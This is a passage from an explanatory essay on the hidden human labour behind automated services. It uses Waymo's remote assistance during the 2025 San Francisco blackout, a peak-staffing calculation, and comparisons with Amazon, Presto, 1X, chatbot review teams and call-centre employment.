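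The 70 agents are also a small part of the staff. Waymo's letter mentions mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare the cars for passengers. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a depot worker whose job includes removing human faeces from the back seat. Taxi drivers often clean their own cars, so a fair comparison of labour per trip would have to include the depot workers.

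The ratio may have changed since February. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, or more than 230 if each car needed half as much help. Waymo could manage with 70 agents only if the help each car needs fell by 85%.

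### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service.

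Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to ordinary traffic. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting stops as cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's figures.

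The cars coped with most of the dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the failures affected people who weren't using the service. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

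Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction between advice and control matters less here than Waymo suggests in its letter. Although the cars did not need an agent to avoid a crash, some needed one to get moving again.

### Staffing for the worst hour

The average number of agents at work on requests is

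$$\text{agents busy} = \frac{\text{requests per hour} \times \text{minutes per request}}{60}$$

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car needs help once every two hours, which produces 400 requests an hour. If each request takes one minute, they keep about seven agents busy. The company has 20 agents on duty, about three times as many as it needs on average.

Then the power fails, and all 800 cars ask for help within a few moments. Twenty agents can answer 20 requests a minute, so the last car waits 40 minutes. Answering every car within two minutes would take 400 agents. The extra 800 requests raise the day's total only from 9,600 to 10,400, which is still enough work for only about seven agents when averaged over 24 hours. A company could truthfully publish that average without revealing that the service would have needed 400 agents for a few minutes.

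A larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare staff only if its cars need help independently of one another. The number of busy agents then typically varies by about the square root of its average, and a margin of three times that amount is nearly always enough. A company with work for an average of seven agents would need about 15 on duty, while one with work for 70 would need about 95. But a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update affects many cars at once, so peak demand for agents grows in proportion to the fleet.

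Companies can also limit peak demand on remote staff without hiring more people. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and an internal alert warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about traffic lights that are out. Zoox, another taxi company, says it will take cars out of service if its remote staff become too busy. Aurora's lorries are designed to stop safely if they get no answer from staff, but hundreds of taxis stopping at once could block a city.

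Some failures also need more than quick answers from agents. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking one another, so agents who treat each car separately may struggle to clear them. A remedy for blackouts also leaves other failures unaddressed. On 4 July 2026, for example, driverless cars were stuck in San Francisco's traffic lanes after the fireworks, and KQED reports that a city supervisor submitted a letter of inquiry about it.

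California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets standards for remote staff and requires companies to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds. Companies must also report each "immobilization", but a stop counts only if the car is in a traffic lane and somebody then has to fetch it or drive it. By Waymo's figures, fewer than one in 25 of the long stops during the blackout would have counted. A car that waited 20 minutes for an agent and then drove on would not appear in the reports, so they will reveal little about how much the cars depend on assistants.

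### Shops, restaurants, home robots and chatbots

Waymo's ratio cannot be applied to general-purpose models. A taxi does one job in a limited area and can usually stop when a situation is unclear, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its customers do much of the supervision themselves. Several other products have relied on the provider's own staff, to very different degrees.

Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take, so that they can leave without queuing to pay. In April 2024 The Information reported that the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India, and that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this, saying that the staff mainly labelled video to improve the software and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the software was unsure. Part of the disagreement is about how to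 classify the work, because labelling a recorded visit can be both training labour, which improves the next version of the software, and operating labour, which a customer's receipt depends on.

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated human order-taking. The vast majority of orders had needed human intervention, which customers who got the right meal would have had little reason to suspect.

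Home robots can take up far more of an operator's time per request. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its \$20,000 NEO in October 2025, it said that its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned, if the owner agreed. The operator is busy for the whole chore. One half-hour session a day for each of 1,000 owners would occupy about 21 operators if the sessions were spread evenly over 24 hours, or 250 if they all took place between six and eight in the evening. Recordings of these sessions can train the robot, so the need for operators may fall as it learns more chores.

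Chatbot companies use staff to review dangerous conversations. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that when its software detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or refer the case to the police. The post did not give the team's size. Even if a service with a billion conversations a day flagged only one in 100,000, staff would have 10,000 to review daily. At five minutes each, that would take more than 100 full-time staff, although a typical user would never encounter them.

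### What call-centre jobs can show

Customer service employs far more people than remote assistance, and chatbots now answer many of the questions that telephone agents used to handle. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. The Straits Times (2026), in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, reports that the Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its industry association.

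These figures are compatible because they cover different places, periods and jobs. Work can move from rich countries to the Philippines while the global total shrinks, and the Philippine figure includes other outsourced office work as well as call centres.

Neither figure measures how much customer service depends on people, because employment also varies with the number of enquiries and the time each one takes. Suppose enquiries rise by 20%, a chatbot resolves a fifth of them, and the rest take 10% longer because they are harder. The work left for people changes by a factor of

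$$1.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.1 \approx 1.06$$

Employment would rise by about 6% even though the chatbot was doing a fifth of the job. Employment could also fall without any AI, for example if a company made its website clearer and fewer customers needed to call.

Job totals can also combine jobs lost to AI with jobs that keep it running. Waymo hires its Philippine assistants through outside vendors. If those vendors count as outsourcing firms, each assistant who helps driverless taxis past obstacles adds one job to the same industry total that chatbots may have reduced by replacing telephone agents.
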